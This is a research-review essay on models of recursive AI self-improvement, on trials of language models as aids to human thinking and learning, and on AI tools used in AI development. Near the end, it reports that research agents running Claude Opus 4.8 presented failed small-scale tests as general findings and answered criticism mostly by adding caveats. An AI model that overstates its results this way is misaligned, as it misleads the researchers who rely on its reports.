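Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from ranges meant to span the published evidence, and 49 per cent met both conditions. Tadepalli stresses that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the choice of ranges. The model also counts only the computing that runs AI researchers, so it can't show whether a shortage of computers for experiments or training would stop an explosion.

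The simulation is more useful for deciding what to measure. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of the draws. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together.

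### Laboratories that improve one another

Epidemiologists describe a disease by its reproduction number, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for AI research:

reproduction number = (feedback gain × share that gets through) / rate of hardening

The feedback gain is how much a small improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research. Some of that gain is lost, for example when people can't check the AI's results quickly enough. Hardening is how much harder the improvement makes the next one. For the growth equation with partial substitution, the reproduction number is *a*λ/β.

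In a hypothetical case, an improvement makes research 3 per cent more productive, half of the benefit gets through, and the next step becomes 2 per cent harder. The reproduction number is 0.75, so the effect of the improvement dies away. If the laboratory speeds up its testing so that three-quarters of the benefit gets through, the number rises to 1.125 with no change in the AI, and the effect grows. In Burtsev's basic model, adding staff or computers speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. Fast progress is therefore poor evidence that a loop has become self-amplifying, and a loop that has just crossed the threshold of 1 may look ordinary.

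Research groups also use one another's results, and this can carry a whole community over the threshold when no member crosses it alone. Suppose there are three laboratories. One unit of improvement at any of them leads to 0.5 units of further improvement at the same laboratory and 0.3 at each of the others. The first laboratory makes an improvement of 10 units:

1. In the next round, the first laboratory gains 5 units and each of the others gains 3, for a total of 11.
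2. In the round after that, the first gains 4.3 and each of the others gains 3.9, for a total of 12.1.

The total keeps growing by 10 per cent a round because the network's reproduction number is 1.1. Each laboratory's own number is 0.5, so if the laboratories had kept their results secret, the first would have gained 5 units, then 2.5, and the process would have died out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham et al., 2026) derives a closely related threshold.

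In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that a group that makes only 1 per cent of the progress it uses gets almost no feedback from its own work. Burtsev's network is consistent with that, because the feedback the group doesn't get goes to everyone else. The network also expresses mathematically the claim by some of Hanson's readers that the whole computer industry was the real UberTool. A community can pass the threshold without any one company getting far ahead, so Hanson's doubts about secretive small teams don't rule out an explosion across an industry.

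Burtsev illustrates the model with scenarios that have two fixed markers on an arbitrary scale, one for broadly competent AI and a higher one for AI that performs far better. Without feedback, getting from the first to the second takes 72 years. Even feedback too weak to cross the threshold shortens this to about 53 years, and very strong feedback shortens it to less than six months. No one has directly measured the strength of feedback, so Burtsev chose values that produce different outcomes, and the times should not be read as forecasts.

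In all these scenarios, research gets harder without bound as AI approaches the limits of current methods. A loop that crosses the threshold therefore falls back below it, unless a new approach makes further improvement possible.

### Feedback across the economy

Feedback loops can also connect different kinds of research. For example, better software can help engineers design better chips, which run the software faster. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model the economy as a network of research sectors, where progress and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. They add a second loop in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive in their model if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

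Another invented example shows why a small amount of automation outside software might matter. One unit of progress in software leads to 0.9 further units in software and 0.2 in chips. One unit in chips leads to 0.6 in software and 0.1 in chips. Progress in either sector alone would slow down, but the reproduction number for the pair is about 1.03.

In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assumed that AI fully automates software research and 5 per cent of research in other sectors. The model reached a singularity, a point at which growth becomes infinite, within six years. They also report that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if task automation advances fast enough.

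The result depends heavily on both "ifs". The share of work left to humans limited earlier tools, and fully automating software research removes that share in the software sector. Someone who doubts that AI can do all the work of software research has no reason to accept the six-year figure. The result is more useful as a warning against studying software alone, since an estimate of λ/β slightly below 1 for software doesn't show that the whole economy is below the threshold.

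### The time each round takes

In the growth equation, a ratio even slightly above 1 leads to infinite technology at a definite date. Users of such models generally expect them to stop fitting before then. Ord argues that the prediction comes partly from treating improvement as continuous. Real research proceeds in steps, because someone has to design, train and test a new AI model before it can help build the next.

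Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If this time can never fall below some minimum above zero, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period. Each round produces a finite improvement, so there is no singularity, however large the improvements become. A singularity requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. Yudkowsky's imaginary chip engineers, who ran on their own chips, met this condition because each round took half as long as the one before. Ord traces a similar model to a 1985 paper by Ray Solomonoff.

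Actual rounds of improvement take from seconds, for adjusting the software around a finished model, to decades, for replacing the machines that print chips. The fast rounds change only a small part of an AI system and probably run out of improvements quickly. The delay between rounds also limits growth in Burtsev's model. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month delay before each improvement helps the next, the effect of an improvement can't double faster than about every ten months, no matter how many researchers or computers a company adds.

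Ord therefore considers an explosion that happens in stages more plausible. Growth first accelerates as AI takes over research and the rounds get shorter. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth may settle at a constant rate, perhaps a very high one, and it eventually slows as AI nears some limit. Such a process could still be extremely disruptive. For example, a quantity that doubles every month grows 4,096-fold in a year, even though its growth rate stays constant.

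Early figures may not reveal which path a process is on. Suppose some measure of AI grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after. These figures would not be enough to predict a singularity, because if growth kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would still be finite at every date. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report how long their rounds of improvement take, which would show whether those times are shrinking or approaching a floor.

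## Language models as aids to thinking, 2022 to 2026

In 2008 Yudkowsky objected that a text editor doesn't help anyone think of good sentences and arguments. A language model can help with both, because it is trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people could ask it in a browser for a draft, a plan, a criticism or an explanation. A widely available tool could now do some of the reasoning that earlier tools had left to their users.

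Several of the trials since 2022 tested people again after taking the model away, to separate the gain in use from the retained gain. Many of the trials used GPT-4 or models of a similar age. Newer models are more capable, so the gains in use may be larger today.

### Early trials at work

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant had learned from text written by the company's top performers. Riva and colleagues report that agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more issues an hour. The least skilled and least experienced agents resolved 30 per cent more. The most skilled became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

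In 2023 researchers tested GPT-4 with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. Losey (2024), in *Report on the First Scientific Experiment*, reports average gains of 40 per cent in quality and 12 per cent in productivity on 18 realistic tasks. According to *Who the Agent Rewards*, consultants who started below average improved by 43 per cent and those above it by 17 per cent. The paper adds that the gap between strong and weak performers also narrowed in an earlier trial of business writing. Some of this narrowing may be a statistical effect. If a trial ranks people by a single earlier task, the bottom half includes some who had a bad day and would have improved anyway.

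Lawyers showed a similar pattern. *AI lawyers quicker happier better*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, describes a trial in which GPT-4 made people more efficient at legal tasks but improved the quality of work only for the less skilled. In another legal experiment, all participants used AI to revise a memo they had written. The weaker memos got better and the stronger ones got worse.

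A plausible explanation is that the models supplied competent, standard work. This helps weaker performers partly by replacing their own work, and it can lower the performance of people who would have done better alone. A narrower tool leaves more of the reasoning to its user. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues gave law students legal complaints in which an AI had highlighted passages, and the highlighting cut the time they needed by 30 per cent.

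Judging each person's work separately can also hide a loss of variety. Riva and colleagues describe an experiment in which readers rated stories as more creative when the writers had received ideas from GPT-4, but those stories were more alike. In a later experiment, rewarding originality led writers to copy fewer of the model's suggestions and made their texts more varied, though still less varied than texts written without AI. Losing variety matters more for inventing new tools than for answering customers, because a group that tries fewer ideas may miss the best one.

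### Three months with patent lawyers

The early trials did not establish whether people who gained the most while using a model would also keep the most afterward. The economist David Autor and colleagues tested this with experienced professionals, over a longer period than most experiments. They gave a random selection of 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms an AI assistant for drafting patents. The trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, shows that the lawyers were also trained to use it and that the investigators included Google employees.

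The Signal, a newsletter, reports the main results. Lawyers with the assistant wrote better drafts than those without it, by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90, and junior lawyers gained the most. After three months, the researchers gave both groups a different task, marking up a document without AI. The lawyers who had used the assistant did better by 0.32 standard deviations. Senior lawyers accounted for this advantage, with a gain of 0.45, while juniors showed no average gain. More of the juniors who had used the assistant did well than juniors in the comparison group, but more also did badly.

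Autor and colleagues suggest that people may need prior expertise to turn assistance into lasting ability. A senior lawyer who sees an unfamiliar way to word a claim can tell whether it is good and why, and can use it again. The seniors may also have learned more from the training, which could explain part of the gain they retained.

### When a team beats its better member

A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Most of the experiments used older, non-generative AI, and all took place in laboratory sessions.

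An invented example shows how this can happen. An AI classifies 90 of 100 X-rays correctly, and a doctor working alone gets 70 right. The doctor then sees the AI's answers and overrules 20 of them, correcting 6 mistakes but replacing 14 right answers with wrong ones. Together they get 82 right, more than the doctor alone but fewer than the AI alone. To improve on the AI, the doctor would have to be right in more than half of the disagreements. Chess players found that this becomes harder as the AI improves.

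Later work has turned to AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps. Riva and colleagues describe an evaluation by Shao and colleagues, who randomly paired professionals with five agents for tasks from their occupations. The most skilled quarter of workers did better than the agent alone in 74 per cent of comparisons, compared with 27 per cent for the least skilled quarter. Part of this gap arises because the researchers estimated workers' skill from the same results. The results also depend on automated grading. Workers who clarified the goal for the agent tended to score higher, but those who simply exchanged more messages with it did not.

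Novices gained most in the early trials and experts did best in this one because the trials used different comparisons. The early trials compared people using AI with people working without it, while this one compared people using AI with the AI alone. Suppose an AI scores 70 alone. A novice scores 40 alone and 68 with the AI, and an expert scores 75 alone and 85 with it. The novice gains 28 points from using the AI and the expert gains 10, but the expert's final score is 15 points above the AI's and the novice's is 2 below. The first comparison is useful to employers who want to improve weak staff, and the second to those deciding whether the task still needs a person.

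Shao and colleagues also found that trust in the agents rose more among less skilled workers after they used them. If these workers are also worse at spotting errors, trust may grow most among the people it harms most, although nobody has tested this. In an older experiment with non-generative AI, making people stop and think before accepting advice reduced their overreliance on it, but they also liked the system less, so companies may be reluctant to build tools that way.

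### Taking the assistant away

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading, with 1,222 American adults recruited online. People in the AI group worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so anyone in this group could get the right answer by typing "answer?". Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone in the experiment was given three more problems to do alone. They could skip any problem without penalty. The table gives the results for those last three problems.

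| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved version | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably overstated the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could qualify by copying answers. The rule removed 43 people from the control group and only 6 from the AI group, which left more weak performers among those who had used AI. The second experiment screened everyone beforehand with a test without AI, and gave the control group a sidebar that also disappeared. The gap fell from 17 points to 6, or about one extra unsolved problem for every six people. The difference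 in skipping was too small to rule out chance.

In all three experiments, the increase in skipped problems was about half as large as the drop in problems solved, so some of the loss may come from people not trying. Their pay did not depend on correct answers, so they had little reason to try harder. People facing an exam or a client might behave differently. The researchers also tested people immediately, and nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

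In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the final problems. The 27 per cent who said they had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, and the 12 per cent who said they had not used the AI solved 89 per cent. The control group solved 77 per cent. These groups had all done about equally well on the first test, so the difference is not simply that weaker people asked for answers. But people chose how to use the AI, and those who ignored it may have been more determined to begin with.

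### Learning mathematics, code and puzzles

Students in school have more reason to try than people doing an online survey. Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students who practised mathematics with or without GPT-4 and then took an exam without it. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 got practice grades 48 per cent higher than students without it, but exam grades 17 per cent lower (for example, 41.5 instead of 50).

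Another group used a version of GPT-4 that gave hints written by teachers instead of solutions, which removed most of the loss. The underlying model was the same, so the harm came from how it responded. The students who got hints ended up about as good at mathematics as those who had practised without AI, but not clearly better.

Shen and Tamkin tested adults learning for their work, asking 52 software developers to complete a 35-minute task with an unfamiliar library (a collection of ready-made code). Some were given an AI chat assistant. On a quiz taken without AI immediately afterwards, developers who had used the assistant scored about 50 per cent and the others about 67 per cent. With so few people, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 30 points. Developers who asked the assistant conceptual questions or requested explanations tended to learn more than those who handed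 over the task, though here too the developers had chosen how to use it.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, measured ability before assistance as well as after it. Their 124 participants arranged six objects to satisfy five logical rules, first alone, then for 20 minutes with or without help, and then alone again. The help came from a simulated assistant that was always right. Each request revealed the place of one randomly chosen object and carried a small points penalty, which was lower for one group than for the other.

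All three groups got faster. The number of objects they placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 without AI, 1.66 with expensive AI and 1.32 with cheap AI. People with cheap AI therefore improved, but less than people who practised alone. Wu and colleagues' evidence for that difference is weak, since a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five under the usual two-sided test. Accuracy at the end was about the same in all three groups.

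People who spent a larger share of their time on each puzzle working alone before asking for help improved more. Once the researchers allowed for this and for initial ability, how often people asked made no clear difference. Someone who works on a puzzle for two minutes and then checks one position may therefore learn more than someone who asks at once, even if both ask equally often.

### Trials in which people learned more

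AI has also helped people learn in several trials. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They let some students use AI and supervised everyone in person. About 70 per cent of those allowed to use AI did so, most often to have concepts explained.

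Students who had access to AI while studying scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than those without it on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, and 0.21 higher a week later. Both groups also wrote a second essay that week without help. Graders rated the AI group's essays 0.24 standard deviations higher, though that difference could be due to chance. Both groups had studied for about the same total time, but the students with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching.

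Contractor and Reyes then compared students by how they had used the AI. Students who had it do the writing submitted much better essays in the first session, but that advantage was gone a week later. Those who had used it for explanations still scored higher on the test. Only 9 per cent of AI users, or about seven people, had it do the writing, so this comparison is weak evidence by itself.

In a physics course at Harvard, Kestin and colleagues compared an AI tutor with a classroom lesson built around active exercises, a more demanding standard than no teaching. Each of the 194 students had one lesson of each kind. Riva and colleagues report that students learned more from the tutor, and in less time. However, Kestin's team had designed the tutor on teaching principles, and they tested students immediately after each lesson.

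People can also learn from an AI's example. In a series of experiments on writing cover letters, practising with an AI tool improved people's writing more than searching the web for tips or getting personal feedback from experienced editors. People who only looked at a letter the AI had revised, without practising further, improved as much as those who practised with the tool. Professional Go players seem to have learned from superhuman programs in a similar way.

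*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that adults with less education kept a modest benefit from AI after it was taken away. They answered questions about a work problem better if they had earlier analysed it with AI. Because the questions concerned the same problem, the experiment doesn't show that they could solve a new one.

The customer-support agents kept part of their improvement in how many issues they resolved when their assistant went down. An outage is a useful natural test because the agents were still serving real customers and had not signed up for an experiment. New agents had probably picked up some of the best agents' methods by reading the assistant's suggestions many times a day. This evidence comes from a single company and occupation.

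### Offloading the task or the practice

Riva and colleagues distinguish offloading a task from offloading the practice that builds a skill, a distinction that explains much of this disagreement. A historian who asks an AI to format her footnotes loses nothing she wants to keep. A student who asks it for the argument of his essay misses the practice in constructing arguments that the essay was assigned to give him. The same request can be harmless for the historian, who no longer needs that practice.

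A simple formula separates two effects:

learning = time spent thinking × learning per minute

An AI tutor can increase how much a student learns per minute of thinking, because he gets an explanation just when he is confused. An AI that supplies answers reduces the time he spends thinking. If explanations make each minute 30 per cent more productive but the student spends 40 per cent less time thinking, he learns 1.3 × 0.6 = 0.78 times as much as before. Contractor and Reyes kept the time available the same for everyone, so their students had little chance to learn less by spending less time thinking. Students doing homework can lose learning this way because they can stop when they finish early.

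Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that randomly steered learners towards particular ways of using the same AI tool, including Bastani and colleagues' experiment with hints. In four of them, discouraging learners from having the AI do the work raised later test scores by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. In the fifth, written guidance reduced the pasting of questions but didn't raise exam scores. In the sixth, learners gained no more from a tutor with more built-in guidance than from ChatGPT. These experiments are stronger evidence for the explanation than comparisons of people who chose their own approach, but the two exceptions show that discouraging shortcuts doesn't guarantee learning.

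Liu and colleagues propose another explanation for their result. People who have just watched a machine answer in seconds may come to expect problems to take seconds, so working alone seems more effortful than before. Offloading one problem would then make offloading the next more tempting. This fits the extra skipping, but the experiments did not measure how effortful the problems felt.

People may also misjudge what they are learning. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, students who were not allowed to use AI guessed that it would have raised their score on the later test by 25.5 percentage points, but the actual effect was 3.9 points. Students who were allowed to use it guessed 3.0 points, which suggests that they had a fairly realistic view of its effect.

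The distinction also separates people who lose a skill from people who never acquire it. Experts can lose skills. Endoscopists in several centres found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before they began to use an AI that detects polyps. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without it. The AI was not a language model, and other changes, such as a different mix of patients, may have contributed to the drop. The danger is greater for trainees in one respect, because trainees who have always had the tool may not know what skill they lack, while an expert who declines has a former standard to return to.

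### Core abilities

Most of these trials measured a particular skill. In *Efficiency Without Cognitive Change*, Benítez, Ceballos and colleagues (2025) asked whether using ChatGPT changes the more general abilities that intelligence tests measure. They randomly assigned 30 adults to do eight sessions of puzzles, quizzes and other exercises over four weeks, either with or without access to ChatGPT. Before and after, everyone took four parts of a standard intelligence test, covering arithmetic, vocabulary, similarities between words, and missing details in pictures.

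People using ChatGPT scored 1.45 standard deviations higher than those without it on trivia, 1.25 higher on a crossword and 0.98 higher on a set of arithmetic and logic problems. They had no clear advantage in brainstorming or riddles. The two groups' scores on the four parts of the intelligence test changed by about the same amount.

That last result rules out only a very large rise or fall in these abilities after a few hours of use. If people's scores before and after correlate at 0.8, which is plausible for such tests, then with 15 people in each group the margin of error on the difference between the groups' gains is about plus or minus 7 points on an IQ scale. An extra year of education adds between about one and five points, so the study could easily have missed an effect of that size. Benítez and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was too small to detect subtle changes.

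It agrees with the three-year trial of 204 children, in which abacus lessons barely changed spatial working memory. Nobody has run a trial of that size and length with language models.

### The longest follow-up

Few experiments with language models last more than a day. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a longer one by Barcaui, in which 120 people studied with or without an unrestricted chatbot. On a surprise test 45 days later, those who had used the chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower. The patent lawyers' trial ran for three months, and its result was better for those who had used AI.

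*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), the longest follow-up found, used 30 months of school records for 26,811 students in one Chinese county. A survey in June 2025 asked the students when they had first used generative AI, and about 80 per cent had used it by then. The researchers took the change in each adopter's scores since the month before they started and subtracted the change over the same period among students who never started. For example, if adopters' scores fell from 100 to 85 while the other students' scores rose from 100 to 102, the estimated effect would be minus 17.

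After six months of use, homework scores had risen by 18 per cent and the time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but scores on monthly exams taken without AI had fallen by 20 per cent. Entrance exam scores fell by 24 per cent for high school and 18 per cent for college, though the losses took about two years to reach that size. By the formula for learning, students who cut their homework time by 30 per cent would have had to learn 43 per cent more per minute to learn as much as before.

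These losses are far larger than those in most of the experiments. The drop in monthly exam scores equals 1.4 standard deviations, or about half that when measured against the spread of scores within a single subject. The students were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the estimate is valid only if adopters' scores would have followed the same course as other students' without AI. A teenager who loses interest in school may both start using AI for homework and do worse in exams, and the estimate would then include a decline that AI did not cause. The two-year estimates also rest on the very few students who had started using AI by mid-2023.

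About four in five AI users finished their homework faster than the fastest students without AI, and the losses were concentrated among these users. AI users who spent as long on homework as students without AI did about as well as them in exams. This pattern would be expected if skipping practice causes the harm, but it could also arise if the faster users had lost interest in their studies. Strömberg and colleagues report that the two groups of AI users had similar earlier grades, which makes lost interest a less likely explanation but does not rule it out.

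*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. It finds that generative AI reduced both study time and learning, based on millions of records from a commercial platform for learning mathematics over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared. It compares problems that differ in how easily AI can solve them, and supervised with unsupervised work. This method doesn't require asking students when they started using AI, but it can't show how their mathematics changed outside the platform.

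The harm may not be permanent. Strömberg and colleagues found that the loss after five months of use fell from about 25 per cent among students in early 2023 to about 16 per cent by June 2025, perhaps because students or teachers had adapted. Nobody has followed students into jobs where they must work without AI or supervise it. It is also unknown whether someone who skipped years of practice could catch up quickly when they needed the skill. None of these randomized trials of adults lasted longer than three months, so the patent lawyers' gains could still grow, fade or reverse.

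## AI tools in the making of AI, 2025 to 2026

Engelbart wanted toolmakers to be the first users of their own tools. AI companies now follow this plan more closely than his laboratory could. Their engineers use language models to write and test the code that produces the next models, so the tool does part of the programming, whereas NLS only made code easier to edit. The strength of this loop depends on how much faster the tools make programmers and how much of that speedup carries over to producing a better model.

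### Nineteen per cent slower

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial for METR with 16 developers, who contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on their own project for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Random assignment then determined whether the developer could use AI for each task. Because the developers had defined the tasks beforehand, using AI to split work into smaller pieces or write longer code could not improve the result.

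The developers completed 246 jobs, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude models from early 2025. They expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. Jobs took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. After the study, the developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20 per cent.

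The slowdown is now a historical result, measured with old models and developers who knew their code unusually well. Their projects averaged more than a million lines and had strict standards, and fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. The gap between what they believed and what was measured matters more today, because many later claims about AI's benefits rest on what users believe.

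In August 2025 METR started a larger trial with newer tools, involving ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI cut the time tasks took by 18 per cent for the returning developers and by 4 per cent for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more for the returning developers, and from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more for the new ones.

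METR considers even these results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the gain. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

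A trial can greatly understate the time AI saves if developers leave out the jobs where it helps most. In a hypothetical case, a developer has eight jobs that take two hours each, which AI shortens by a tenth, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. Across all nine, AI cuts the time from 36 hours to 16.4, a saving of 54 per cent. If he leaves the long job out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of 10 per cent.

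### Faster work and more valuable work

But without AI, that developer might never have done the 20-hour job. When a tool makes tasks faster, people take on extra ones, and some of those are not worth much. Uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a defined kind of work, can therefore be much larger than the gain in the value of the work.

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week. She spends 30 hours on her usual work, where AI does not help, and 10 using AI to build charts that would have taken 90 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's output would have taken 120 hours, so her uplift in time is threefold. But if the charts are worth only as much as 15 hours of her usual work, she has produced 45 hours' worth of value in 40 hours, a gain of 12.5 per cent.

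METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI tools increased the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, while the median reported increase in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. For one of the value questions, the median answers were 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and a predicted 2.5 times for March 2027.

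These answers may be too high. METR found public work to check for only two of the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two questions, and it was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they remembered the 2025 trial. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer.

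### A company that set out to double its output

Company records don't depend on what people remember. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses them to track 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for checking, and merging makes it part of the product.

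By April 2026 the average had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month per active developer. Other things at the company had changed too, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of other developers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the increase came gradually with further use.

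The size of this gain is uncertain because developers chose how heavily to use AI, and the more productive ones may have used it more. Two stricter methods found average gains after adoption of only about 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant by the usual standard. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that builds up with use.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target merely by cutting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Starting to use AI raised output by 44 per cent in codebases created since 2022, and by a statistically uncertain 12 per cent in older ones. This difference may help explain why Becker and colleagues found no benefit in large, mature projects.

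The extra code still needed checking. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. At least one person reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89 per cent, and an AI reviewed 84 per cent, up from about 19 per cent. Changes that developers later had to undo did not become more common, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but problems that make code harder to maintain could take years to appear.

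### From lines of code to finished software

The same pattern appears in a much larger dataset. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows developers' output after they adopted three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete a task alone.

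| Output | Level after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A developer who writes 17 times as much code therefore releases only 30 per cent more software. The speed-up formula gives a rough estimate of how much of the work the tools leave unchanged. If AI makes one part of the work 2.8 times as fast, as the figure for commits suggests, and leaves the rest alone, that part must have been about 36 per cent of the original work for releases to rise to 1.3 times their earlier level. The other 64 per cent would limit releases to 1.56 times their earlier level even if coding were instant. If lines of code measure the speed-up better than commits do, the limit is 1.32 times, and developers have almost reached it.

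The calculation treats every release as the same amount of work, so it overstates the untouched share if developers now put more into each release. People may also adopt a new tool just before a busy project, although Demirer and colleagues tried to rule this out by matching on earlier activity and testing tools that don't use AI.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human work at later stages, such as reviewing changes and launching the product. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort at 0.25, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. In Tadepalli's model of AI research, with a tenth of the work left to people, an elasticity of 0.25 would limit the rise in research effort to about 22-fold, instead of the several hundredfold that Tadepalli's main estimate allows. The 0.25 figure is based on data, but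 the data come from ordinary software, which is only a loose guide to AI research.

Users may also be a limit. New applications have become more common in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new applications in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. The new applications may be poor, or people may need time to find them.

### What the AI companies report

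Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. It also reports that engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. These are the company's own figures, and they measure output near the top of the table above, where gains are largest. The share of code is also a poor measure of who does the work, since a compiler generates all the machine code in a program but the programmer still decides what the program does.

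At Anthropic, too, AI tools leave part of the work to people. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has become the bottleneck as Claude produces more code.

In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" at 26 per cent in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Leads" describes a level of autonomy at which people still supervise the work. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and they could overstate what another model contributed.

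The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. OpenAI based the claim on its own measurements. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. His reading can be correct even as Claude leads a growing share of Anthropic's work, because a company can hand over more tasks without its models getting better at the hardest ones.

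Staff surveys are a weaker kind of evidence. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, released with the model in April 2026, says that employees reported a fourfold uplift. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* questioned the use of such surveys in an earlier Anthropic report because people find it hard to judge their own gains.

### Two research questions, six days

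In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents' ability to do AI research, working from outside the AI companies. They used the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, separate credits for experiments, and full web access. An author from each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

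The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired machines that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. But the reviewers clearly rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

Both agents began with sensible ideas, much like those of the human researchers, but gave up on them too soon. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both agents tested their most ambitious ideas on small, artificial datasets and, when the tests failed, reported this as a general finding. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, objected that a few unsuccessful signals do not show that no useful signal exists.

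AI reviewers found many of the same faults while there was still time to fix them, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model-usage budget unspent.

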